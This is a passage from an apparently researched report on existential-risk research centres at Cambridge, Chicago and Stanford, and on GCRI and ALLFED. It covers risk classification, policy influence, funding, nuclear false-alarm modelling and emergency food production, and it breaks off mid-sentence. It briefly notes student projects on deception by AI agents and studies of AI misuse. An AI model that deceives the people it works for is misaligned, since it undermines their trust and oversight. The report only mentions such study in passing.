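CSER divides its research into biological risks, environmental risks, AI and general methods for managing extreme risks. Its biologists and policy researchers have held workshops on the Biological Weapons Convention and on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. They have also asked experts which questions British biosecurity research should tackle.

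CSER's environmental work covers volcanoes and climate change. One of the early contributions it lists is a study of "pinch points", places where vital infrastructure is clustered near volcanoes. Even a moderate eruption there could disrupt trade or communications far away. Its climate research has concentrated on the conflict, famine and mass displacement that rising temperatures could cause.

CSER's best-known work on AI is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which came out of a joint workshop with Oxford's institute. It surveyed how attackers might use AI to break into computers, cause physical harm or manipulate information, and proposed defences. Amadae and Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, have also written about the risks of using machine learning in nuclear weapons systems.

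CSER's work on general methods began with the hypothesis that researchers who studied these risks together in one centre, with close links to engineers and policymakers, would find insights they would otherwise miss. The project has produced many papers and lectures, as well as a useful bibliography of the field that uses volunteers and machine learning to pick out relevant studies as soon as they appear. But a long list of publications does not test the hypothesis, because specialist centres with the same money might have found as much.

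### Classifying catastrophes by how they unfold

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, best illustrates the general approach. Lists of hazards such as asteroids and pandemics tend to follow the boundaries between academic subjects, which hides what the hazards have in common. Avin and colleagues brought out these common features by classifying risks according to the critical system affected, how the harm spreads and how prevention fails.

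Researchers at the centre define a critical system as one whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce "humanity's ability to survive in its current form". These systems form a hierarchy, with physical conditions such as a stable climate at the bottom, the workings of cells and bodies above them, and ecosystems, technologies and institutions at the top. People die directly when the lower systems fail. The higher ones, such as farming and health care, keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks.

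Most failures stay local, and a regional crop failure becomes a global catastrophe only if something spreads the damage. Avin and colleagues therefore classified the routes by which damage spreads separately. Air and water can carry dust or toxins around the world. Infected travellers can spread disease through airports, and attacks on power stations or hospitals can spread through digital networks. Ideas spread too, including instructions for making a pathogen at home. A threat spreads faster and further if it can copy itself, as viruses and computer worms do.

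Prevention can fail at the individual, institutional or international level. A person may misjudge a danger, a laboratory may have too few staff, and governments may fail to agree on monitoring. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident had an institutional cause, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

Avin and colleagues then drew up a grid with critical systems along one side and ways of spreading along the other. They placed eight scenarios in it:

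- an asteroid impact
- a volcanic super-eruption
- a natural pandemic
- an engineered pathogen
- the collapse of ecosystems
- nuclear war
- AI used as a weapon
- the sudden end of a geoengineering scheme, after which the planet would warm quickly

In the first grid, squares containing several scenarios show where one weakness exposes people to many dangers. For example, asteroids, eruptions and nuclear war all threaten the food supply. A second grid classified six ways of reducing risk, such as nuclear disarmament, asteroid deflection and producing food without sunlight. Avin and colleagues concluded that alternative foods may deserve more attention than first thought, since they would help after any of the three disasters.

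They cautioned that a measure that helps with several risks is not necessarily the best use of money, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each disaster also matter, and the grids contain none of these. The grids also leave out prevention failures. Including them would split each scenario into many smaller ones, since a pandemic that begins with a laboratory accident calls for different precautions from one that begins with poor veterinary surveillance.

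Another weakness is that Avin and colleagues chose scenarios that were already familiar and widely considered plausible, and filled in the squares themselves. An empty square may therefore mean either that a combination is safe or that nobody has thought about it. They proposed asking experts on each system to fill in the classification and keep it up to date, which would help. Until then, the grid is a good way to organise questions, but its crowded squares are weak evidence about where to spend money.

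### Risks that build up in the global system

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) go further in the same direction. They think that much of the field still treats a risk as if it were the same thing as a hazard. Their paper is a review and a conceptual framework, with no new data. It combines research on worst cases with research on complex systems, in which small changes can have large effects that nobody could predict from the separate parts. They divide the causes of catastrophe into four:

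| Cause | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The event or process that starts the harm | Nuclear war or a volcanic eruption |
| Vulnerability | Features of society that determine how bad the result is | Reliance on a few staple grains |
| Amplification | The process by which the damage grows beyond the direct impact | A single ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in trade |
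| Latent risk | A danger that stays dormant until conditions change | Rapid warming if people stopped spraying particles that had been cooling the planet |

Their main claim is that humanity has been growing more vulnerable because of three trends. The world is more connected. For example, the number of air passengers rose from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019. The world is also less diverse, with a few crops, companies and countries dominating food production. And most people now depend for survival on technologies that no single person fully understands.

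Connections help with small shocks but make large ones worse. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow an example in which 100 ladders lean against a wall. If someone ties them together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will. In the same way, trade lets a country with a poor harvest buy food elsewhere, but it lets a failure in a major exporter spread to every customer.

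Companies and governments have reasons to let this happen, because they gain from efficiency in the short term while the rest of the world shares the added risk. Some hazards come from very few organisations. Seventy-eight fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70 per cent of all human carbon dioxide emissions to date, and nine states have nuclear weapons.

Latent risk is the most original part of the framework, and it makes a recoverable disaster harder to distinguish from an existential one. Survivors of a global collapse might be unable to rebuild industry because earlier generations had already burned the easily reached coal and oil. They might also live in groups too small and scattered to cooperate or last. A catastrophe could therefore lead to extinction without making the Earth uninhabitable. Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that any reasoning about a world after collapse is speculative.

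They recommend that governments set up central offices to monitor the whole range of risks, keep backups of critical infrastructure, and divide it into parts that can fail separately. They also accept that any new body becomes part of the complex system it is meant to govern and might make things worse.

The argument about connections is persuasive, but the claim that overall vulnerability has risen is harder to assess. The same trends made people richer and protected them from local famines, and the framework offers no way to weigh these benefits against the greater danger from large shocks. It is also hard to imagine a disaster that would not fit under the four headings, so the framework is difficult to prove wrong. Arnscheidt and colleagues mainly tell researchers what they may have overlooked, whereas Snyder-Beattie and colleagues at Oxford produced a number that other researchers could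 check against fossils and extinction records.

### What its policy work has changed

CSER researchers use several techniques to turn expert opinion into advice. One is the horizon scan, in which specialists look systematically for early signs of new threats or opportunities. CSER's version follows a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts look into a question separately, discuss it, then give estimates that the organisers combine. For fast-moving technologies, the organisers also ask some participants to think like an attacker. The procedure reduces the influence of the most outspoken participants, but it cannot make up for evidence that all the experts lack.

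The fullest account of CSER's results is the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a submission to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. This national assessment helps decide how much public research money each university receives, so Cambridge had a reason to present the work favourably. By then CSER had held two international conferences and more than 35 expert workshops. The submission supports its claims about their influence with 12 items of evidence, half of them testimonials from people who had worked with the centre or knew its work.

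The best-supported claim about CSER's influence concerns Parliament. In 2018 Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and two co-authors recommended an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) for future generations. Such groups are informal and cannot make law. CSER researchers created the APPG for Future Generations with MPs and peers from several parties, and hosted its secretariat for the first year. Julius Weitzdörfer of CSER gave evidence at a meeting on long infrastructure failures, according to the group's own record. The group's coordinator, who was well placed to know, wrote that it would not exist without CSER's research.

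The group's own achievements are less clear. Its members advised civil servants and held an inquiry into long-term policymaking. Lord Bird, who became its co-chair in 2019, credits CSER with making his campaign for a Future Generations Bill possible. The draft bill includes some of the 2018 recommendations, but it has no legal effect unless Parliament passes it.

CSER's part in *Laudato si'*, the Pope's 2015 letter on climate change, is easier to overstate. CSER says that workshops it helped organise at the Vatican fed into the letter. Partha Dasgupta, the Cambridge economist who chaired the centre, co-organised a workshop there in May 2014, before CSER had hired its first postdoctoral researchers, and later spoke to the Pope about climate change. Dasgupta, working with the Vatican's own academies, seems to deserve most of the credit.

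The submission also links *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* to OpenAI's decision in early 2019 to delay publishing some of its results. OpenAI did delay publication, which matched the report's recommendation. But the supporting testimonial comes from a manager at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, and not from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of why the company acted. The submission's evidence for a "significant influence" on a European Commission paper about AI is a copy of the advice that CSER sent, which proves only that the Commission received it.

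The House of Lords set up a committee on risk planning in October 2020, and researchers at the centre submitted evidence to it. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues applied the three-part classification to policy. They urged the government to look for weaknesses shared by several hazards and to seek international limits on military AI, especially where it affects nuclear weapons. The committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), quoted the submission on the need for international agreements. The committee also cited SJ Beard, another CSER researcher, who warned against the "hype" around methods for studying the future and said that good work in this field should be open to challenge.

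These citations are documented but small effects. The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses. It found that the government's risk assessment did not account for cascading failures, which is very close to CSER's view, but other witnesses had also called for systems thinking. CSER also had ties to the committee. It notes that the committee's members included Rees and Des Browne, a former defence secretary who was a research affiliate of the centre. Their presence makes the agreement weaker evidence that CSER had persuaded outsiders, though it does not make the findings wrong. In its own summary, CSER fairly claimed only that some of the committee's recommendations had appeared in earlier reports by the centre and others.

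More recently, Amadae told Physics Today, CSER has placed researchers inside government agencies to advise on arms control and online regulation. One of Arnscheidt's co-authors was on secondment to Britain's science and technology department. Another researcher has developed a bond index to help large investors see where their money goes and avoid fossil fuels or AI if they wish. CSER staff have also joined role-playing exercises with military leaders, to show them how easily their decisions can make conflict more likely. Amadae found it "eye-opening" how readily they could be persuaded to buy more types of weapons. These examples show that officials and officers are willing to work with the centre, but it is unknown whether they later decided anything differently.

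### The master's degree and the 2026 conference

In 2025 CSER began a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. The first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds that included mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics. They were due to graduate in July 2026, and by June some were moving into jobs in finance, the civil service and think tanks. CSER plans to admit its first doctoral students in autumn 2027, and some of the master's students are interested in staying on.

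The degree may matter more than any single study. A class of 30 is more than twice the 14 staff mentioned in *About us*, and graduates can bring their knowledge of the subject to organisations that would never commission a report on human extinction. But one class is too few to judge by, and nobody yet knows how many graduates will be working on these risks in ten years.

CSER also teaches people who are not enrolled at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* announced a free online textbook and course on the state and possible future of nuclear arsenals. For researchers, the centre runs the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. The 2026 call for posters, C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*, gave governance as the theme, with sessions on climate, AI, nuclear weapons and pandemic preparedness. Participants had to pay their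 own way, though a limited number of bursaries were available.

### Why it has lasted

Cambridge's centre has survived while Oxford's institute closed, and the reasons can only be inferred from their histories. One likely reason is that CSER's founders and leaders had close ties to the university. Rees had been Master of Trinity College, Price held a chair in philosophy, and Dasgupta was an emeritus professor of economics. They were probably better placed than Bostrom to deal with complaints early, although there is no public record that they had to.

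CSER was also useful to Cambridge in ways administrators could recognise. The university entered the centre's policy work under philosophy in the 2021 assessment, which helped make the case for the subject. At Oxford, Bostrom's institute had frustrated the philosophy faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh had seen the consequences of uncooperative behaviour there and may have learned from them, but this is a guess.

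CSER has also changed directors, while Bostrom led Oxford's institute from beginning to end. A centre that can replace its leader is less exposed to one person's weaknesses. The turnover also has a drawback, because Connelly had been in the post for less than 18 months when CSER had to look for a new director.

Teaching gives the university another reason to keep the centre, since students pay fees and need permanent teachers. Bostrom had protected his researchers from teaching. But CSER's degree began only in 2025, and the larger institute around it dates from 2023, so neither can explain how the centre survived its first decade. They seem more like attempts to make it harder to close.

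It is also too early to say that Cambridge has found a safer model, because CSER is only 14 years old. When Oxford's institute was that age, in 2019, it had recently received the largest grant in its history, and the hiring freeze began the following year.

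## The existential-risk programmes at Chicago and Stanford

The programmes at Chicago and Stanford grew out of undergraduate courses and still put most of their effort into students, whereas Cambridge's centre did research for a decade before it offered a degree. At each university, two professors from different subjects started a class about the end of civilisation. Each university later added a summer fellowship in which students spend ten weeks on a research project.

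### Chicago's laboratory and its doomsday class

Daniel Holz is an astrophysicist who works on black holes and has chaired the board that sets the Doomsday Clock. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, he and the sociologist James Evans planned a course called "Are We Doomed?", which they first taught online in spring 2021 to more than 75 undergraduates. University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?* called the class a "proving ground" for the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), which Holz was still planning. XLab's summer fellowship began in 2022, apparently under the laboratory's earlier name, the Chicago School of Existential Risk.

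In winter 2024 the class met once a week for almost three hours and covered nine threats, UChicago News reported. The syllabus, Holz and Evans's *Are We Doomed?* (2024), began with nuclear war and its close calls. Rivka Galchen wrote in the New Yorker that the reading list included films, novels and chapters of Ord's *The Precipice*. One group of students made a board game in which players survive disasters and collect technology until they can leave Earth. In 2021 a student rewrote the children's book *Goodnight Moon* for doomsday. Holz wanted students to stop taking civilisation for granted, and thought the hard part was to inform them "without leaving them despondent".

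More than 100 students from around the world have taken part in the summer fellowship, which takes 20 to 25 a year. Holz told Physics Today that their projects have covered deterring a nuclear-capable Iran, tracking pandemics through wastewater, and deception by AI agents. XLab also supports student research during the year, and undergraduates run an AI safety group with its own speakers and fellowship.

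The fellowship's subjects have narrowed. In 2025 the University of Chicago invited projects on AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons and problems that make other risks worse, such as climate migration. Fellows could take $7,500 with free housing and meals, or $9,500 without. The university's notice for the next year, *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*, invited work on AI safety, nuclear security or the overlap between them. This fits awkwardly with Holz's view that students are not satisfied when told to pick a single threat.

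Money may be part of the reason. The Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023) records a grant of $380,000 for a postdoctoral fellowship, courses and the summer programme. Open Philanthropy has supported the summer fellowship since 2023. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2024)* lists a grant of $301,800. Good Ventures' 2025 record of the same name lists $244,728, one of two grants totalling $380,800. Open Philanthropy made the 2025 grants through a call for work on the risks of very advanced AI, and the narrower fellowship came a year later. The timing suggests a link, but Holz may also have been following what applicants wanted to study.

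### The Nobel laureates' declaration

XLab's most prominent event was an assembly on nuclear war in July 2025. The physicists Brian Schmidt and David Gross, both Nobel laureates, first suggested it with Holz, according to Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war*. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago for three days, ending on the 80th anniversary of the first atomic bomb test. XLab hosted the assembly with Pugwash, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Outrider Foundation, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025).

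The participants held private discussions and agreed on a text only "just under the wire", according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Life itself*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the text as *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). It described nuclear war as the only challenge that "could end civilization in an afternoon", made 13 calls to action and urged world leaders to return to diplomacy. The signatories accepted that fear of nuclear war had helped keep some stability, but thought it reckless to depend on fear forever. UChicago News attributed the declaration to 13 laureates and 40 experts, fewer than had attended, so some participants may not have endorsed it.

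Karen Hallberg, the secretary general of Pugwash, called the proposed steps urgent and realistic, but said that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons would prevent a tragedy. It is unclear whether any government acted on the declaration. XLab's share of the credit is also hard to judge, because Pugwash and the *Bulletin* had already been organising scientists against nuclear war for decades. The assembly shows that a small teaching programme can help bring together people governments might listen to, if its founder knows them.

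### Stanford's initiative

Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford, grew up in Omaha near an air base that he thought Soviet missiles were especially likely to hit. In 2017 he wrote to Paul Edwards, a scholar of nuclear war and climate change whom he had never met, to suggest a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards agreed within half an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). They first taught it in spring 2019, and by the next year it had about 100 students.

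The course covers nuclear war, environmental damage, engineered pandemics and AI that does not share human aims. In 2020 students had to propose a threat to humanity's existence and then work out how to reduce it. Luby and Edwards used COVID-19 as a lesson, though they did not treat it as an extinction risk. Edwards pointed out that the huge changes in behaviour during the pandemic were reducing global carbon dioxide emissions by only 5 to 8 per cent, which suggested that individual choices could not replace new infrastructure.

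Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $250,000 so that Luby and Edwards could add student research and a speaker series. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) followed in May 2020. Its approximately 20 undergraduate members came from the course and from Stanford's effective altruism group. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) reported that Open Philanthropy would fund 10 to 20 summer projects at $7,500 each; funding every proposal would have cost millions.

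SERI is a programme within the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which belongs to Stanford's institute for international studies. This gives students access to people with experience of government, such as Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty and spoke at SERI's 2021 conference. But being part of CISAC does not guarantee staff secure jobs. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, noted in *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (about 2021) that Edwards did not have a tenured post and that grants and gifts paid for his work. It asked donors for $100,000 a year towards his salary and another $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher.

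Founders Pledge strongly recommended SERI, but its recommendation relied on research by Open Philanthropy, SERI's main funder, which had also given Founders Pledge money for other work. By June 2022 SERI had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $185,000 from two other funders linked to effective altruism, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

SERI was still active in 2026. CISAC announced that every in-person place at SERI's April symposium had been filled, and Luby was due to give the closing talk. Stanford University's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* (2026) offered $8,000 for ten weeks of mentored research, ending in a poster and a presentation. Unlike Chicago's fellowship, it accepts only Stanford students. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* lists the extinction class alongside introductions to AI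 safety and AI governance.

### How bacteria could replace lost harvests

Luby and Stanford engineers are also developing a way to feed people after a catastrophe. It is a bioreactor, a tank in which bacteria called methanotrophs turn waste methane into protein. These bacteria live wherever methane and oxygen meet. The project grew out of research on making plastic from the bacteria. *Transforming greenhouse gases into food*, an account by the researchers, reports that the plastic seemed to benefit fish and other aquatic animals that ate it. This led the engineers to work with Luby on food.

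An operator feeds methane, oxygen, ammonia and a few minerals into water containing the bacteria. They use some of the methane's carbon to build new cells and turn the rest into carbon dioxide, which releases the energy they need. García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Methane Single Cell Protein*, write the reaction as:

CH₄ + 1.453 O₂ + 0.104 NH₃ → 0.521 CH₁.₈O₀.₅N₀.₂ + 0.479 CO₂ + 1.687 H₂O

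The formula CH₁.₈O₀.₅N₀.₂ stands for the bacterial cells, which take up about half the carbon. One kilogram of methane makes about 0.8 kilograms of dry cells. The operator removes the water, breaks the cells open to make them easier to digest, and dries them into a powder that is about 70 per cent protein. None of these steps needs sunlight or farmland.

In normal times the powder would feed farmed fish. Stanford Human and Planetary Health Initiative's *Transforming Methane into Fish Feed* explains that the team chose Bangladesh because waste there gives off more than 2,000 tons of methane a day and imported ingredients make up over half the cost of fish feed. The researchers have built a laboratory reactor and plan a larger one to find out whether the process is profitable. If it is, Luby hopes reactors will spread before a disaster, so that some capacity already exists when food runs short.

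García Martínez and colleagues, most of them from a non-profit that studies food after disasters, calculated what the method could do in a nuclear winter, when smoke might prevent normal farming for five to ten years. Storing enough food for that long would be extremely expensive. Crews working around the clock could build protein plants in about a third of the usual time. The plants could then supply 7 to 11 per cent of the world's protein needs at the end of the first year, and all of those needs after two and a half to four and a half years. The powder would cost $3 to $5 a kilogram in shops.

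On those figures, methane protein is a useful backup, but too slow to prevent a famine alone. Food reserves would run short within months, so people would also need foods they could produce sooner. Giving 8 billion people 60 grams of protein a day would also take roughly 2,500 large plants, each making about 100,000 tons of powder a year.

In a famine, people would also have to eat the powder themselves instead of feeding it to fish as Luby's team now plans, because animals return only 3 to 31 per cent of the calories in their feed. But untreated bacteria contain so much nucleic acid (DNA and RNA) that eating a lot of them could cause gout or kidney stones. Heat treatment can remove much of the nucleic acid, though a plant built for fish feed might not have the equipment.

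If local reactors captured all 2,000 tons of methane that Bangladesh's waste produces each day, they could make about 1,100 tons of protein, enough for some 19 million people, or roughly a tenth of the population. No real system would capture all the methane. The reactors would also need electricity, ammonia and spare parts, and García Martínez and colleagues assume that industry still largely works after the catastrophe. That assumption is plausible after a volcanic eruption but much less so in countries that have just fought a nuclear war.

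### How the programmes compare

The bioreactor is better seen as the work of a SERI professor than as the work of SERI. The project's listed partners and funders include Stanford's energy and international offices but not SERI, and it began in an engineering laboratory. The research of the two programmes is therefore difficult to compare, since both are led by professors who have their own work elsewhere in their universities.

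| | Chicago's XLab | Stanford's SERI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Holz, a physics professor | Luby, a professor of medicine, and Edwards, who had no tenured Stanford post in about 2021 |
| Other research posts | Postdoctoral fellowship, supported by a 2023 grant | Postdoctoral researchers, some of whom teach |
| Grants of known size | About $1.1 million, 2023 to 2025 | About $1.7 million, up to June 2022 |
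| Degree | None yet | None, but the course led to a track in an existing major |
| Research | Student projects on several risks | Student projects, conference proceedings, scenarios and papers |

The grant totals show that both programmes have depended on a few donors. They do not show which programme is richer, because they cover different years and leave out any money from the universities. Neither programme is known to have permanent research posts of its own.

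SERI has the more visible research record. Its publications include two volumes of conference proceedings and a study of how one disaster can set off another. Luby Lab's list of existential-risk papers includes work on whether language models would escalate military crises, but also a study of teenagers' mental health in flooded parts of Bangladesh and a review of care for people injured by landmines. The last two are worthwhile subjects but have little to do with human extinction, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how much SERI has learned about extinction.

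Holz has the more ambitious plan for teaching. The 2023 grant was meant to help XLab work towards a minor in existential risk studies, backed by active faculty research groups. He now hopes to offer a degree, and told Physics Today that the ultimate goal is "to create a new discipline". Cambridge already has a master's degree, but a discipline also needs academic jobs for its graduates. Hilary Greaves, quoted by Founders Pledge, warned that philosophers may regard very applied work as intellectually undemanding, so doctoral students often put it off until later in their careers. A minor would do little to change that. Permanent posts in the subject would help more, but both programmes seem to lack them.

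### Where the students went

The number of former students of either programme who now work on existential risks has not been established. Founders Pledge thought it plausible that SERI would persuade some students to spend their careers on these risks, but warned that the effect would be slow and hard to measure. An undergraduate may need many years to reach a position of influence, and the programme will be only one of several things that helped them get there.

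Selection also makes the effect harder to measure. Students who give up a summer to study nuclear war or AI are probably interested already, so a long list of successful alumni would not prove that the fellowship changed anyone's plans. SERI had a chance to test this in 2020, when it received more good proposals than it could fund. Comparing how the students it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly turned down fared over time would give a much fairer estimate than counting alumni.

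The best argument for student programmes is that they are cheap and reach people early. The $100,000 that SERI wanted for one postdoctoral researcher would fund 12 summer stipends at the 2026 rate. Ten weeks is long enough for a student to learn a subject, meet people in the field and decide whether the work suits them. Those who choose medicine or engineering instead may still use what they learned, as Holz wants.

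But 12 students for a summer cannot replace a researcher who stays for years, because the students leave just as they begin to know their subject. Cambridge's parliamentary group, for example, needed staff for longer than a summer. Mentors can continue the students' work, but only if someone pays for their time or they already hold a secure post in another field, as Holz and Luby do.

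## Two institutes without a host university

Unlike the programmes at Chicago and Stanford, two small American non-profits have no host university. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) studies how catastrophic risks affect one another. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) works out how people could eat if harvests failed around the world.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

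Seth Baum, a geographer, and Tony Barrett, a risk analyst, founded GCRI in 2011. Its people were spread across different cities from the start. According to Krakovna, most were in New York, San Francisco and Washington. The core team peaked at five in 2021 and 2022. In late 2024 Barrett left for a job at the US Department of Homeland Security, leaving Baum, who lives in New York, as the only core member. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) states that the institute considered disbanding. Baum took full responsibility for its size, but also described a "siloed environment" in which people preferred work on single risks to GCRI's work across them.

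The annual report gives no budget, but GCRI has certainly been short of money at times. De Neufville invited people anywhere in the world to collaborate with the institute, but regretted that it could not pay them.

Baum argues that the risks should be studied together because a remedy for one may worsen another. For example, a country that built nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids could make war more likely. GCRI published an analysis of that trade-off in 2019.

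### How a false alarm could start a nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is the clearest example of GCRI's approach. It models a war between the United States and Russia that begins when one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. Weather, a faulty computer chip, wild animals and a training tape loaded at the wrong time have set off false alarms. GCRI's *New Paper* cites a 1995 incident in which Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian rocket as proof that the danger outlived the Cold War.

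The American warning procedure has three stages:

1. One type of sensor, such as a satellite that detects the heat of a launch, picks up a possible attack. Operators hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate.
2. If a second type of sensor, such as radar, also indicates an attack, they call a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president and the defence secretary, who must decide whether to launch before incoming missiles make a coordinated reply impossible.

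The leaders might have half an hour to decide if the missiles seem to come from another continent, and almost no time if they seem to come from a submarine near the coast. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries wait for satellites and radar to agree in calm periods, but act on either one alone in a crisis. Acting on one leaves more time to decide but lets more false alarms through.

The model is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to assess nuclear power stations. It works back from an accident to the events that would have to combine to cause it. In calm periods three things have to go wrong together, so their values multiply:

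rate of mistaken launches = rate of serious false alarms × P(alarm reaches the final stage) × P(leaders launch)

If, to use invented values, a serious alarm occurred every two years and each of the other steps had a 1 in 100 chance, a mistaken launch would happen about once in 20,000 years. During a crisis, a mistaken launch could also happen if operators failed to explain even a first-stage alarm before time ran out. Whether or not there is a crisis, leaders might also mistake a nuclear terrorist attack for a strike by the other country.

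To put numbers on these steps, Barrett and colleagues used public records of American false alarms from 1977 to 1983, earlier estimates of how often crises occur, and experts' estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism. They gave each uncertain input a range of values and ran the model repeatedly with values drawn at random from each range.

They then tested two ways of reducing the risk, which GCRI (2020) summarised. Each country could keep its nuclear-armed submarines further from the other's coast, so that leaders had longer to recognise a false alarm. Or both could lower their alert level part of the time, which would make them less likely to believe a false alarm. Both measures reduced the risk of inadvertent war in the model, but Barrett and colleagues did not recommend either because they had not studied the effect on deliberate war.

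The hardest input to estimate is the chance that leaders would launch on a false alarm. None ever has, which suggests only that the chance is not very high. The alarm records cover seven years in one country, and Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Russian systems work much like American ones. They also treated crises as independent of leaders' choices, although leaders can start or calm them. They ran a second version in which nobody believes an alarm in calm periods, which rules out a launch on a false alarm in those periods.

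These weaknesses weaken the estimate of total risk more than the comparison of remedies, because a measure that halves one factor in the formula halves the risk along that route, whatever the other factors are. GCRI later expanded the work to cover 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and 60 historical incidents.

### GCRI with one core member

Baum (2026) has since argued that experts who give neutral advice straight to officials weaken democracy by leaving out ordinary citizens, and he counts much of his own career as part of the problem. He now wants experts to help citizens organise, as the campaigners for nuclear arms control did in the 1980s. He credits those campaigns with helping to end the Cold War, though this is hard to prove. He concedes that citizens can also organise for bad policies.

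GCRI remains active. In March 2026 it published a collection of articles on world peace, and in August a report on militaries that Baum wrote with four colleagues. It also helps newcomers, and in 2024 it advised 23 people and had three fellows, one of whom was working on developing the field in Africa. But an institute with one core member depends on that person's health, interests and willingness to continue.

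### Feeding people when harvests fail

David Denkenberger, an engineer at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, founded ALLFED with Ray Taylor in 2017. According to ALLFED (2025), its team was spread over 28 countries that year. It describes most of its team as part-time or voluntary.

ALLFED plans for losses far outside normal experience. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, examined harvests from 1961 to 2023 and found that a typical country lost about 30 per cent of its crop production in its worst year, usually because of drought. Worldwide falls of more than 5 per cent were rare, because bad years in one place coincided with ordinary years elsewhere.

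Two kinds of disaster could ruin harvests nearly everywhere at once. One is a loss of sunlight after a nuclear war, asteroid impact or huge volcanic eruption. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, cite an estimate that yields could fall by up to 90 per cent in the worst year after a war between the United States and Russia. The other would disable industry without affecting the weather. Solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, cyber-attacks or a pandemic could each bring down electricity grids, as Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues explain in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. Farmers would then run out of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel.

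If the sun dims but factories still work, people could make protein by growing bacteria on methane from natural gas, a process Stanford's engineers are developing, or by growing other bacteria on hydrogen. They could also convert breweries to make sugar from plant fibre, farm seaweed, build simple greenhouses and move cold-tolerant crops to places where they would still grow. ALLFED's researchers calculate that moving crops alone could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. That would save many lives, but if production had fallen by 90 per cent, doubling it would still leave the world with a fifth of its normal harvest.

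Factory-made food is much less useful if industry has failed. ALLFED has therefore studied how to plough with animals, run generators on gas from wood and turn household ovens into wood stoves. A large nuclear war could both block sunlight and disable industry. ALLFED's modelling suggests that a war between the United States and Russia would directly destroy only 3 per cent of the world's industrial infrastructure, but that broken supply chains might reduce industrial output by 25 per cent.

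### What would happen to the food trade

After a nuclear war, countries with failed harvests would try to import food. Earlier studies had assumed either that trade would continue as usual or that it would stop. A 2022 study by Xia and colleagues found that famine could kill more people than the war itself. It assumed that trade would stop and that people would adapt little, according to Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*.

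Jehn and colleagues looked for something between these extremes. They built a network from United Nations data for 2022, in which each country is a point and each link is the tonnage of a crop that one country sells to another. They did this separately for wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, which supply about 60 per cent of the world's calories, and left out the smaller trade flows. They then applied a simple rule:

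exports afterwards = exports before × (1 − share of yield lost)

A country that loses 30 per cent of its yield therefore cuts every export by 30 per cent, and its customers cannot look for new suppliers.

They compared two disasters with similar median losses of wheat. One was a war in which India and Pakistan used 250 nuclear weapons and put 37 million tonnes of soot into the air, which could cool the land by up to 8°C. The other was a worldwide loss of industry, at the stage when farmers had used up their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides.

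| Crop | Imports lost when industry fails | Imports lost when soot blocks sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 20–30% in most countries, up to 40–60% in some | Up to 100% in countries such as Norway and Mongolia |
| Rice | 20–30% in most countries | 30–50% |
| Maize | Losses spread evenly around the world | Most or all in nearly every northern country |
| Soya beans | 20–40% in most countries | Heavy losses among customers of the United States, smaller ones among Brazil's |

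Most countries lost 50 to 100 per cent of their imports in the dark scenario and 25 to 50 per cent in the industrial one, though many of the industrial losses for wheat and rice were nearer 20 per cent. Losses were larger in the dark scenario because cold does most harm at high latitudes, where the United States, Canada, Russia and Ukraine grow much of the grain that other countries buy. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left. Rice imports would fall less because India, the largest exporter, would stay fairly warm and depends less on industrial supplies.

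Jehn and colleagues also measured how far each country's circle of trading partners changed. They sorted countries into groups that trade mostly with one another, then calculated:

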